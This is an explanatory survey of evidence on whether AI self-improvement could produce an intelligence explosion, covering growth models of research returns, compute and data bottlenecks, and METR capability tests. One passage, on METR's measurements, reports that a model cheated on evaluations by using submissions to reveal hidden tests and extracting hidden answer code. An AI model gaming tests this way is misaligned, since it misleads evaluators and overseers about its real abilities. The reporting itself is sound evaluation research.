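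In *What Happened With Bio Anchors* (2026), the blogger Scott Alexander says he thinks the forecast's general approach held up well but its date now looks about twenty years too late. The biggest error was underestimating software progress. Cotra assumed that better methods would make training about 30% more efficient each year, but later data put the figure at about 200%, a tripling every year.

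Her main source was a study of image recognition, in which the computing needed to match a 2012 system had halved every 16 months, an improvement of about 68% a year. She lowered this rate further because she expected progress on a narrow, well-defined task to be faster than progress towards human-level AI. Later research suggested the opposite, since an easy task has fewer improvements left to find than a task at the frontier.

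Alexander estimates the combined growth from computing and better methods at 10.7-fold a year, compared with an expected 3.6-fold. Growing by twelve orders of magnitude takes about 22 years at the expected rate and about 12 at Alexander's. With the new figures, a later version of Cotra's model gives a date of 2030.

A reply, *Contra Alexander's Half Defence of Bio Anchors*, objects that the hard part was estimating how much computing power human-level AI needs, and that Cotra got this seriously wrong. Nobody can fully check that estimate until someone builds such a system. Cotra's error about software progress is easier to establish, and it made human-level AI look further away than it was. The revised date is still no more reliable than the comparison with brains, and it refers to the first capable system. Alexander notes that self-improvement had barely begun to have an effect by 2026,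 so it doesn't explain why progress was faster than Cotra expected.

### Why evolution's success may be misleading

Anyone asking how hard it is for intelligence to evolve must live somewhere it already has, which creates an observation selection effect. Shulman and Bostrom compare a universe where human-level intelligence evolves on most planets with life to one where it evolves on only 1 in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ of them. In both, every civilisation that evolves will find that evolution succeeded on its own planet. If this effect cancels the evidence from our own existence, evolution's success on Earth sets no upper limit on how hard intelligence is to produce, because Earth could have been extremely lucky.

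Whether it cancels the evidence depends on an unsettled question in philosophy. Under the Self-Sampling Assumption, you reason as if you were a random member of some class of observers, such as all intelligent beings. All of them live on planets where intelligence evolved, whether such planets are common or rare, so our existence isn't evidence either way. The Self-Indication Assumption adds that your existence favours theories with more observers like you.

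For example, suppose a fair coin decides whether ten people or a thousand will exist, and you know only that you are one of them. Under the self-sampling assumption alone, you think both outcomes are equally likely, but if you add the self-indication assumption, you think a thousand people are 100 times as likely as ten.

Applied to evolution, self-indication strongly favours the universe in which intelligence is common. Even if the other evidence made the lucky-Earth theory a trillion trillion times as likely, someone using self-indication should still bet ten billion dollars against it to win a cent. Shulman and Bostrom recognise that many people will distrust such a strong conclusion from so little observation. A sceptic can reasonably reject self-indication, but then has to consider the rest of the evolutionary record.

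### Evidence from animals and timing

The selection effect guarantees that our own ancestors passed every step needed for human intelligence, but not that any of those steps happened twice, so octopuses are useful evidence. Our last common ancestor with them lived at least 560 million years ago and was a tiny wormlike animal with a very primitive nervous system. Octopuses still evolved memory, visual communication and tool use. Crows and elephants also developed impressive abilities on separate branches. A crow named Betty, without any training, bent a straight wire into a hook to retrieve a bucket of food. So evolving complex learning and tool use from a simple nervous system probably didn't require extraordinary luck.

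Luck could therefore have played a part at several points. Slides by Shulman give three possibilities: human-level intelligence is relatively easy to evolve once nervous systems exist; there is a hard step between crows or chimpanzees and people; or the common ancestor's brain was unusually easy to extend. That ancestor already had a nervous system, which evolved only once, and it may have had other features that fossils would not show. Human-level intelligence also appeared only once, but the first species to reach it may have prevented others from doing so.

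Timing provides another clue, because intelligence appeared well before Earth becomes uninhabitable. Suppose intelligence needs n very unlikely steps in a fixed order. The chance of completing them all within time t is proportional to tⁿ. So among planets that produce intelligence within a habitable period T, the share that do so by time t is

$$\left(\frac{t}{T}\right)^{n}$$

Intelligence took about 4.5 billion years to evolve on Earth, which may be habitable for about 5.6 billion years in total. If evolving intelligence required seven hard (very unlikely) steps, about 22% of the planets where it evolved would get there at least as early as Earth did. With twenty steps, 1.3% would, and with a hundred, about one in three billion. Intelligence on Earth therefore probably didn't require dozens of hard steps. The same model implies that at most one hard step occurred in the six million years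 since our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees.

But this limits only the number of hard steps, not how hard each one was. A single step with odds of 1 in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ would fit the timing. The physicist Brandon Carter even used the timing to argue that intelligence is rare. Intelligence took a large part of Earth's habitable period to appear, and there is no obvious reason why evolution should normally take about as long as a star lasts. He thought it more likely that intelligence usually takes far longer than a planet has, and that we see only the rare exceptions.

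The evolutionary evidence moderately supports the view that human-level AI is not extraordinarily hard to build, at least if the remaining difficulties are in brain design and not in the nervous system. It is much weaker evidence about continued self-improvement, because evolution improved brains by selecting among animals, and until very recently no animal used its intelligence to design a better brain. Evolution also provides no example of intelligence far above human level.

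### Whether a mind can redesign itself

Another argument is that any mind is too complicated for a mind of the same ability to redesign. Yampolskiy's comparison with a squirrel trying to understand its own brain is one version. Taken literally, the argument applies to both difficulties, since it implies that people couldn't build a human-level AI and that such an AI couldn't design a better one.

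But trial and error can improve a system that nobody understands, as it did with animal brains and the Darwin Gödel Machine. Many of the changes don't work, which could make improvement slow or expensive without making it impossible.

People who expect rapid self-improvement sometimes argue the opposite, that an AI should find it much easier to improve itself than a person would because changing code is much easier than operating on a brain. But today's programs may be easy to change because they are simple compared with the people changing them. Moving electrical charges in a memory chip isn't obviously easier than moving matter in a brain. Programming is easy partly because people invented languages that let them write readable instructions instead of setting each bit. They could invent these languages because the programs were simple enough for them to understand.

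An advanced AI may not have this advantage over its own mind. A programmer can make a payroll program apply a new tax rate by editing the line that sets the rate. But a neural network contains billions of numbers, and no particular one of them controls how well it reasons about biology, so being able to edit them all doesn't help much without knowing which ones to change. People know a fair amount about how genes and education affect children, but that doesn't tell them how to rewire an adult's brain. An AI might be in a similar position even if it knew exactly how its developers had trained it.

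Software has other advantages that don't depend on its being simple. An AI can make a hundred copies of itself, change each one differently, test them all and keep the best. It can restore the original if a change goes wrong, and training a new version takes far less time than raising a child. These advantages make trial and error easier, though they are smaller when each test needs a long training run or a slow real-world experiment. The comparison between code and brains is therefore mainly about whether improvement can continue once a capable AI exists.

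### Computational complexity

The last of these arguments comes from computational complexity theory, which studies how the work needed to solve a problem grows as the problem gets larger. The travelling salesman problem, for example, is to find the shortest route through a set of cities, and no known method is guaranteed to do this in a reasonable time for every large set. Related problems come up in designing computer chips and managing memory. If designing intelligence involves many such problems, a much smarter AI might be able to design only a slightly better successor.

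The technologist Ramez Naam offered a numerical version. He supposed that the work needed to design a mind grows with the square of its intelligence, and that an AI is twice as intelligent as the whole team that built it. The AI can do twice as much design work as the team, but this is enough only for a mind √2, or about 1.41, times as intelligent as the team, which is about 70% of the AI's level. If designing a mind is this hard, each new generation is less intelligent than the last and there is no runaway growth.

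The pseudonymous writer Gwern replies in *Complexity no Bar to AI* that Naam's calculation can't be literally right, because the AI could copy itself and get a successor that is just as intelligent. A more plausible reading is that the same amount of computing buys a smaller improvement each time. Improvement then slows down if the AI's resources are fixed, but it may continue if the AI can get more computers.

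Complexity results also usually describe how hard it is to find an exact answer in the worst case, while practical work often doesn't involve the worst case or require an exact answer. By 2007, programs had found a route through 1,904,711 cities within 0.0474% of the shortest possible length. Chess and Go become enormously complex as the board grows, but AI plays both far better than people do. Gwern quotes the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who points out that machines could overtake people without a perfect method for every hard problem, as long as their imperfect methods were better than ours.

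Gwern's other main reply is that the theory leaves out constant factors, such as faster hardware and more efficient code. Two systems can face the same growth in difficulty while one runs a thousand times faster, though how much the speed helps depends on the problem. If the work grows with the square of the problem's size, a thousandfold speed-up allows problems about 32 times as large. If the work doubles with every added item, the same speed-up allows only ten more items. The reply is therefore stronger against Naam's square law than for truly exponential problems, where constant factors help little and approximation matters more.

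Even a small advantage in ability can have large effects. Gwern compares the chess champion Magnus Carlsen at his peak with the best chess program of 2016. The program's rating gave it about a 94% chance of winning each game, ignoring draws, but a 99.8% chance of winning a five-game match. Animal brains also suggest that diminishing returns don't prevent large consequences. Humans have about 86 billion neurons, 113 times as many as a cat. Gwern doubts that each extra neuron added as much intelligence as the one before, but the total gain was still enough to put humans in control of the planet.

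These replies show that computational complexity doesn't prevent AI from becoming much more powerful than people, but not that self-improvement would speed up. A chess program can beat the world champion almost every time even if each further gain in its rating takes longer than the last. Gwern argues that improvement doesn't have to continue forever to matter, since it could stop well above human level. That is a good reply to people who think AI will remain weak, but it doesn't answer those who only doubt that there will be an intelligence explosion.

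Complexity theory provides little reason to doubt that people can build an AI researcher, because human brains already do research under the same mathematical limits. It is more relevant to whether self-improvement would continue, but it can't settle that question because the answer depends on the returns to research, which the theory doesn't quantify.

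## Whether each improvement is harder to find than the last

If AI systems take over AI research, each improvement adds to the supply of research effort but also uses up one of the easier improvements. The returns to research, r, measure which effect is stronger. Most recent papers on the question adapt the economist Charles Jones's 1995 model of economic growth.

### The growth model

Let A be the level of software, defined so that doubling A halves the compute needed to train a model to a given level of ability. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues report in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) that better methods cut the training time needed to match GPT-2, a 2019 language model, by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. On that measure, A doubled about every nine months.

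The growth rate of A is

$$g = c \, L^{\lambda} A^{-\beta}$$

where L is research effort and c is a constant. The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much extra effort helps. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the growth rate. If it is 0.6, doubling them raises the growth rate by only about 52%, because some of them duplicate each other's work. The exponent β (beta) measures how quickly improvements get harder to find. If β is 0.5, the same effort produces about 29% slower growth each time A doubles.

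With a fixed human staff, any β above zero makes growth slow down. But once AI supplies the effort, L grows with A, because better software lets a company run more AI researchers on the same chips. Replacing L with A gives

$$g \propto A^{\lambda} A^{-\beta} = A^{\lambda - \beta}$$

Growth therefore speeds up only if λ is larger than β, that is, if r = λ/β is above 1. The table shows two cases with λ = 0.6, in which the first doubling takes 12 months.

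| | β = 0.5 | β = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| r | 1.2 | 0.75 |
| Length of each doubling compared with the last | 93% | 115% |
| Second doubling | 11.2 months | 13.8 months |
| Tenth doubling | 6.4 months | 42 months |
| First ten doublings together | 7.5 years | 20 years |

Ten doublings would take ten years at a constant pace, so an r of 1.2 saves only two and a half years. At that r, the equation gives infinitely many doublings within 15 years, which no real system could achieve, but the early years would look fairly ordinary.

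The starting pace also matters. If the arrival of AI researchers initially made progress ten times faster, the first doubling would take 1.2 months. Even with r at 0.75, software would improve a thousandfold in two years. So a loop that slows from the start can still transform AI if it starts fast enough.

Ord uses the same model but defines r as 1 + λ − β. His threshold is also 1, but the two cases in the table would have r values of 1.1 and 0.8 under his definition.

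### Why harder ideas don't settle the question

Outside AI, there is good evidence that ideas get harder to find. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), the economists Bloom, Jones and colleagues found that doubling the density of computer chips took more than 18 times as many researchers in the 2010s as in the early 1970s. Cunningham and colleagues cite the same pattern in industries from agriculture to semiconductors.

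This shows that β is above zero, but not that r is below 1. If software and research effort both grow at steady rates, the extra effort exactly offsets the extra difficulty, so r equals the growth rate of software divided by the growth rate of effort. In other words, r is the number of times software doubles each time effort doubles. Chip density doubled about 20 times over the period, while research effort doubled just over four times, so r for chips was about 5. If denser chips had automatically supplied proportionally more chip researchers, progress in chips would have accelerated.

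In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), Yudkowsky identified this as the central question and called it the return on cognitive reinvestment. He proposed that people on each side write down the returns they expect and say which past observations would prove them wrong. He had already pointed out in his 2008 essay *Recursive Self-Improvement* that a long run of easy improvements might be followed by a stretch where they are scarce. A single value of β averages over both periods.

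### Estimates of r

In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) compares his own estimate with those published by Erdil and colleagues (2024), Davidson and Houlden (2025), Ho and Whitfill (2025), and Forethought, in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). Forethought concludes that feedback could overcome diminishing returns.

| Source | Data | Central estimate of r | Range |
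|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Tadepalli | Mainly the compute needed to run language models | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Forethought | Several areas of software | none given | 1–4 |

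Four of the five central estimates are above 1, but only one of the five has a range entirely above 1. Two of them also come from the same field, so they aren't independent evidence.

Much of the uncertainty about r comes from not knowing how fast software improves. Cunningham and colleagues assume that research effort and software both triple each year, which makes r equal to 1. They also list several other estimates of software progress. With effort still tripling, r would be about 0.4 if software improved 1.5-fold a year, 0.8 if it improved 2.5-fold, and 2.1 if it improved tenfold. The lowest estimate is for small models and the highest covers every stage of training, so part of the disagreement is about what to count as software.

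Research effort is also hard to measure. Tadepalli bases its growth on staff numbers at AI companies, which rose about 2.4-fold a year. Using the world's stock of AI chips instead, which grew about 3.3-fold a year, would lower his estimate of r from 1.07 to 0.77. In July 2026 OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute used to run coding models had grown 100-fold in six months. If that compute counts as research effort, effort has recently grown much faster than staff, and r would be lower than estimates based on older data unless software progress also sped up.

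According to Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?*, the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas find that each unit of AI progress has cost more than the last and conclude that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. Like the evidence from chips, this doesn't by itself show whether β is larger than λ.

A blog post from CITP, a technology policy centre at Princeton, considers a more pessimistic case, in which the rate of improvement rises only with the logarithm of intelligence. This might happen if designing machines had the diminishing returns seen in chess. Growth would then be barely faster than linear, and ten times as much time would bring roughly 15 times as much intelligence. In the growth model, this means β is about λ + 1. Since λ can't exceed 1, r would be at most about 0.5, which is below all the central estimates in the table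 but within some of their ranges.

### The compute bottleneck

The growth model assumes that running more AI researchers always helps, but they need to test their ideas in experiments. If the compute for experiments doesn't grow with the number of researchers, they may end up waiting for the same chips.

How much this matters depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another. Here, it is the percentage by which a company raises its ratio of compute to labour when compute becomes 1% cheaper relative to labour. If the elasticity is above 1, the inputs are substitutes, so plenty of one can make up for a shortage of the other. If it is below 1, they are complements, and the scarce input eventually limits output.

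For example, suppose that compute K and labour L have equal weights and an elasticity of 0.5. The standard formula for effective research effort F is then

$$F = \frac{1}{0.5/K + 0.5/L}$$

If K and L both start at 1, F is also 1. With ten times the labour and the same compute, F rises to about 1.8. With unlimited labour, the second term in the denominator disappears and F reaches only 2. The table gives the results for other elasticities.

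| Elasticity | 10 times the labour | 100 times the labour | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 2.7 | 5.3 | 16 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | No limit |
| 2 | 4.3 | 30 | No limit |

An elasticity below 1 therefore guarantees a limit, but the limit could be high. At 0.8, research effort could still grow 16-fold before limited compute stopped the growth completely.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, work out what each case implies for a software explosion. They write φ for 1 − β. In the notation used here, their condition is:

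- **Elasticity above 1:** λ must be larger than β, as in the basic model.
- **Elasticity of exactly 1:** λ multiplied by labour's weight must be larger than β. If λ is 0.6 and the weights are equal, β must be below 0.3.
- **Elasticity below 1:** β must be negative, so that ideas get easier to find.

Whitfill and Wu consider the last condition fairly implausible, because growth would then speed up even with a fixed number of human researchers.

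### Why the data support opposite answers

Whitfill and Wu estimated the elasticity from 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They compared the price of compute relative to wages with the amount of research compute per employee. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages, and the companies increased their compute per employee by proportionally more. The estimated elasticity was 2.58, which makes compute and labor strong substitutes.

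But researchers may need experiments close to the size of the latest model, and those models have grown enormously. Whitfill and Wu therefore ran a second version in which the input is the number of near-frontier experiments a company can afford. Each of these experiments became more expensive relative to wages, yet companies spent a growing share of their budgets on them instead of relying more on staff. The estimated elasticity was −0.10, which is impossible in the model but statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that labour can't replace experiments at all.

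Better software doesn't help in the second version, because it reduces the computing power needed for both the experiments and the latest model. A company that needed a tenth of its chips for one experiment still needs a tenth if it uses the freed computing power to train a larger model.

Neither result is reliable. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they set it at one third of training compute for every company and year, based on a report about OpenAI in 2024. This effectively assumes that the number of near-frontier experiments never changed, although the second version depends on how it changed. Cunningham and colleagues cite a later estimate that 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to experiments and 10% to final training runs, a ratio of nine to one instead of one to three. Using the wrong ratio wouldn't bias the results if the true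 ratio stayed constant, but nobody has shown that it did.

There is also a reason to doubt the version that favours substitution, although it relies on better data. If it were correct, accounting for the size of the latest models shouldn't change the answer, but doing so changes it completely. Randomly giving research teams different amounts of labour and compute would be a more direct test.

People who doubt the compute bottleneck argue that more labour can make better use of the same compute. Researchers can choose experiments more carefully, or run them at a thousandth of full size and extrapolate. If AI extrapolates only as well as people do, this gives a one-time increase in the number of useful experiments but doesn't change the condition for an explosion. If AI gets better at extrapolating as it improves, the bottleneck could keep easing.

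Companies can also buy more chips. Cunningham and colleagues describe an economic loop in which better AI brings in revenue, the revenue pays for compute, and the compute produces better AI. They expect this loop to be slower than one based on software alone, but it could sustain growth that software alone couldn't.

Compute may also limit how much a software improvement helps after researchers find it. In an extreme example from Cunningham and colleagues, better methods help only until the level of software matches the amount of training compute. If training compute is 100 on the same scale, raising software from 50 to 100 doubles AI's capabilities, but raising it further has no effect until the company gets more compute. They cite evidence that many past improvements work better on larger models, though the dependence on compute is less strict than in this example.

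### How strong the loop is now

Cunningham and colleagues calculate how much AI would have to help with research for the loop to sustain itself today. They measure capabilities with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Doubling software raises the score by about 4.5 points. If r is 1, the loop sustains itself only if those 4.5 points also double research effort, which is roughly 15% more effort per point.

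They then estimate the actual increase. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when there was no clear evidence that AI made engineers more productive. Anthropic's staff later reported about a fourfold uplift. Going from 1 (no uplift) to 4 over 16 points is growth of about 9% per point, so Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the feedback is "not currently strong enough", although it seems to be getting stronger.

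On these figures, the loop has a little under 60% of the strength it needs. Naam, the technologist who argued that designing smarter minds gets much harder, gives a less favourable estimate, calculating that the loop would have to be "roughly 5–10× stronger" to sustain itself. He still expects AI to do research autonomously one day, but doubts that this will lead to runaway superintelligence without a major conceptual breakthrough.

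The estimates can differ this much because nobody knows the true uplift. Cunningham and colleagues think an uplift of 4 is very likely too high, and any uplift in people's work also overstates the gain in total research. Their method would match Naam's range if uplift had risen to only 1.3 to 1.6. Thomas Kwa, whose argument appears in METR's *Notes*, thinks the increase in code merged at Anthropic implies an individual uplift above 2. With an uplift of exactly 2, the loop would need to be about 3.6 times stronger.

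The average may also hide a recent change. If all of a fourfold uplift came in the last 8 of the 16 points, research effort would now be growing by about 19% per point, which is above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues expect newer models to add more per point than older ones did. In a note for METR (2026), two of them describe the calibration as "very loose" and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. METR's later report on Anthropic attributes most of a recent acceleration there to AI.

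How long it would take to make up the shortfall depends on how quickly the loop is strengthening. If its strength doubled every year, a loop that needed to be 1.8 times stronger would get there in about ten months, and one that needed to be ten times stronger would take a little over three years. At that rate, misjudging how strong the loop is today could cause a fairly small error in a forecast, but the error could be much larger if the loop is strengthening slowly.

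### Doing more tasks and doing them cheaply

The basic model treats enough weak researchers as equal to one strong researcher. Tadepalli objects that this would let some number of first-year computer science students outperform Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. He therefore models improvements in capability (the share of research tasks that AI can do at all) separately from improvements in efficiency (how much work it does per unit of compute on those tasks).

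Efficiency and capability both have to improve quickly enough for an explosion to happen. If only efficiency improves, AI does the tasks it can already do faster and faster, but people limit progress on the others. If only capability improves, a fixed amount of compute has to cover more and more tasks. Tadepalli calculates a separate return for each, and both returns have to be above 1.

His estimate of 1.07 in the earlier table is the return for efficiency. For capability, he uses METR's time horizons and assumes an AI system can do every task shorter than its horizon and none longer. He estimates that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the work that still needs people. If 40% of the work needs people now, 16% would need them after one doubling and about 6% after two. After removing the part of the trend that comes from more compute, he gets a return of 3.45 for capability,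 with a range of 0.60 to 8.22.

Tadepalli then drew 200,000 random combinations of values from his input ranges. Both returns were above 1 in 49% of them. He stresses that this isn't a 49% probability of an explosion, because he chose the ranges to span the published estimates. The more robust result is that efficiency was the lower return in 80% of the combinations. The growth rate of efficiency also accounted for 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, while learning all the other inputs would remove only 24%. No explosions occurred in the fifth of combinations with the slowest efficiency growth, while 85% of the combinations in the fastest fifth had one.

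The capability return is probably less certain than it looks, because AI systems still fail at some tasks much shorter than their time horizons. Naam points out that OpenAI's models completed research tasks of under 15 minutes without help only 86% of the time. If some short but essential tasks remain difficult for AI, the human share of the work could stop shrinking. Tadepalli's model also leaves out compute for experiments and training, so his results apply only if neither becomes a bottleneck.

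### How delay affects the loop

An improvement doesn't help with research until a company has trained, tested and deployed a system that uses it. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, adds this delay to the model, along with a number like the reproduction number of a disease. If each improvement leads to more than one equally large improvement, the number is above 1 and small gains grow. Burtsev calculates it as

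$$R = \frac{\chi a}{\sigma}$$

The term a measures how much research productivity rises as AI improves, χ (chi) is the share of that gain left after development, and σ is how quickly progress gets harder (not the elasticity of substitution). In the basic growth model, a corresponds to λ and σ to β, so R is χ multiplied by r. If r is 1.2 but only 75% of the gain survives testing and deployment, R is 0.9 and the loop fades.

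The delay between successive systems limits how quickly the effect can grow, though it doesn't affect whether R is above 1. With a six-month delay, the extra progress takes at least about 23 months to double if R is 1.2, and at least six months if R is 2. A company can't get past this limit by hiring more researchers, so it would have to shorten the delay.

Ord makes a related argument about the time it takes to go round the loop once, which he calls the generation time. If it has a fixed minimum, AI can't improve without limit in a finite period, however large each improvement is. That rules out the most extreme version of an intelligence explosion, but growth could still be very fast, even faster than exponential. In one of Ord's examples, the growth rate rises in proportion to the logarithm of A, so the logarithm itself grows exponentially. Progress keeps accelerating but never becomes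 infinite.

Burtsev's model also distinguishes fast progress from self-amplifying progress. More money and staff can speed up research without changing R, while a loop whose R has just passed 1 may look at first like ordinary progress. How fast benchmark scores rise is therefore weak evidence of whether AI is amplifying its own improvement.

Progress can also amplify itself for a while and then stop doing so. In one of Burtsev's examples, σ is 2/(1 − x), where x runs from 0 now to 1 at the limit of the current research approach. If χa stays at 5, R starts at 2.5, falls to 1 when x reaches 0.6, and is 0.5 at 0.8. A new kind of AI architecture could move the limit, so it isn't necessarily permanent.

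Several companies can also form a self-amplifying loop together even if none could alone. Suppose two companies each have an R of 0.7 from their own improvements, and each gains another 0.4 from the other's published ideas, tools and former staff. Their combined R is 1.1. This effect would not show up in measurements taken inside a single company.

### What gets lost along the way

The AI researcher Nathan Lambert accepts that AI will become central to building AI, but doubts that the gains will compound. In *Lossy self-improvement* (2026), he writes that an intelligence explosion requires a self-improvement loop that is closed, amplifies itself, and keeps running without losing efficiency. He expects friction to undermine all three, so that progress looks more linear than exponential. As companies use more agents, more of the work will be duplicated, which means a lower λ in the growth model.

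Lambert's main reason is that AI can automate only a narrow part of research. Agents are good at improving a single score, but a more accurate model isn't always more useful, and the best researchers make many ideas work together. He thinks over 90% of the difficulty in the later stages of training comes from getting the last 1 to 3% of performance, especially without making the model worse at other things.

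Lambert also quotes Microsoft's co-founder Paul Allen, who argued that science gets harder as it becomes more complex and noted that patents per thousand people peaked between 1850 and 1900. The patent rate is weak evidence for Lambert's conclusion because it doesn't measure how much each invention improved anything. The argument that automatable research is narrow is stronger because it applies directly to current AI systems.

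*An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares research agents to robots that can pick only low-hanging fruit. Such agents could produce a burst of progress that ends when they run out of easy improvements. For example, if some low-level code already runs at 50% of the highest possible speed, no number of agents can more than double its speed. Further progress would depend on people or better agents making the harder improvements.

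Naam argues in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* that extra agents help solve many problems quickly, but that their benefit shrinks rapidly on harder problems and may disappear. He cautions that few experiments have been done so far. If λ were 0.3 for AI agents instead of 0.6, and β remained at 0.5, r would fall from 1.2 to 0.6. Estimates based on human researchers can't rule out a lower λ for AI agents, because copies of one model may duplicate each other's work more than people do. The copies may also share results faster, which would raise λ.

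The interviewer Dwarkesh Patel disagrees with the sceptics. In a reply that Noahpinion quotes, he compares AI research to mathematics, where AI went from making mistakes when adding four-digit numbers in 2023 to solving a major open problem in 2026. He thinks persistence and easy improvements could take AI research a long way too. The comparison is weakest where compute matters, because checking a formal proof takes little compute, while testing an idea about AI may require a large training run.

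### Training data

A shortage of data is another possible limit. In Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, Tom Reed, a former researcher at the AI policy institute GovAI, says that much of what an AI researcher needs to know isn't written down, such as which experiments are worth running and how to manage huge computing clusters. An AI can't learn this from existing text, however efficiently it learns. Reed thinks that even if every employee of the chipmaker TSMC wore a camera and narrated their work, it would take months to collect enough data, and the first attempt to train on it would probably fail.

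Peter McIntyre runs a company that builds training environments, simulated tasks in which AI systems learn by trial and error. He says a shortage of human experts limits how fast his company can build them, and that rushing produces "slop". Patel expects AI to need enormous amounts of recorded expert work in every field.

If they are right, estimates of r from past progress may be too high for a loop that runs without people. Cunningham and colleagues cite the AI researcher Beren Millidge, who argues that most progress in methods has really been progress in data. If half of past software progress came from data that only people could provide, Tadepalli's efficiency return of 1.07 would fall to about 0.53, with research effort growing at the same rate. But Cunningham and colleagues also cite evidence that most improvements let models learn more from the same data. If so, data would be less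 of a limit.

Tom Davidson of Forethought thinks AI systems will learn to use data much more efficiently. A teenager can learn to drive in about 20 hours, far less practice than self-driving cars have needed, which shows that such efficiency is possible. AI can also create its own training data when answers are easy to check, as in mathematics and programming. Companies already spend billions of dollars a year on outside data, and Davidson expects the market to "find a way" round any shortage.

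Data is probably a smaller obstacle for the parts of AI research that involve code and measurable results than for judgement or physical work. An AI could therefore get much better at optimising AI software without improving as quickly at other things. Cunningham and colleagues think this narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term than a broad one. Even Reed expects these obstacles to lengthen an AI takeoff by several years, not prevent it. If someone expected a takeoff to last one year and it lasted four, the difficulty gap would be 4.

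## Tests of AI systems on AI research

Models of the returns to research assume that AI systems can do the work of researchers, and people can test directly how close the systems are to doing it. Most tests use tasks with an automatic score, such as how fast a piece of code runs. Open-ended research has no such score, so whoever does it must choose the hypothesis, judge the evidence and decide when to give up. AI systems do very well on many scored tasks but have done badly in the few tests of open-ended research so far.

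### METR's time horizons

The time horizon comes from *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). METR timed people with relevant expertise on tasks, mostly in software, then had AI models attempt the same tasks. The paper's main figures are horizons at 50% success.

*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives time horizons of 4 minutes for GPT-4 (March 2023), 40 minutes for o1 (December 2024), 3 hours for GPT-5 (August 2025) and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026).

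A 50% success rate is a low standard for work that nobody checks. If a project has ten steps and an AI has an 80% chance of completing each one, it completes all ten only 11% of the time, unless it catches its own mistakes. Requiring a higher success rate also shortens the horizon a lot. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% success but only 27 minutes at 80%, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. The 27-minute horizon was about the same as for older models, so the progress was mainly on longer tasks.

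### Why METR ran out of tasks

METR can measure a model's horizon only if the model fails some of the tasks. Most of the original tasks took people eight hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), and Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest. Its estimated horizon of 12 hours therefore has a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours. If horizons double every four months, that interval covers about 15 months of progress. Lee reports a warning from David Rein of METR that such estimates are very noisy. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* treats measurements above 16 hours as unreliable with the current tasks. Harder tasks are expensive to add because a skilled person has to spend a full working week doing a 40-hour task to time it.

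Cheating is another problem. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected more cheating than in any public model it had evaluated with the same setup. In one task, the model used its intermediate submissions to reveal hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR's estimate of the model's time horizon depended heavily on how it treated these attempts. Automatic scoring in general is vulnerable to cheating, and self-modifying programs have exploited this since EURISKO.

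### Research tasks with a score

Anthropic tests its models by having them speed up code that trains an AI model. Their versions ran about 3 times as fast as the original in May 2025 and about 52 times as fast in April 2026.

The speedup a model can achieve depends on how inefficient the starting code is. AlphaEvolve got only a 23% speedup on code that Google already used to train Gemini. So the 52-fold result is good evidence that AI has become much better at this type of work, but it doesn't mean that an AI company could train its models 52 times faster.

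The NanoGPT speedrun shows how much the starting point matters. Volunteers in this public competition try to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Since May 2024 they have cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two, in 82 steps. METR used the competition to compare what people and AI spend to get the same improvement, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*. METR estimated that people need about 16 hours for each 1% speed-up, or about $2,500 at $150 an hour. Most of that time goes into ideas that don't work.

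METR then had six AI models continue from a recent competition record, with up to $10,000 each for computing and running costs. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no real progress. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 achieved speed-ups of about 1% and 1.5%. METR's estimates of the "expenditure horizon", the budget below which AI is more cost-effective than people and above which it is less so, ranged from $0 to $3,300. The competition's maintainer thought the project could use about 70% of the AI's ideas, though many weren't very original.

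Agents did better when the AI company Prime Intellect ran a version of the speedrun that counts training steps instead of time. They started from a method that needed 3,290 steps. The latest human entry at that point had a claimed count of 2,600, so improvements of up to 21% were known to be possible. According to *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), the company reported that its agents beat the human baseline. The two results fit the idea that agents are best at finding the easier improvements.

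### METR's November update

In September METR (2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5 on five tasks, including a low-budget version of the speedrun and a test of conceptual reasoning. On 20 November it published a broader update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

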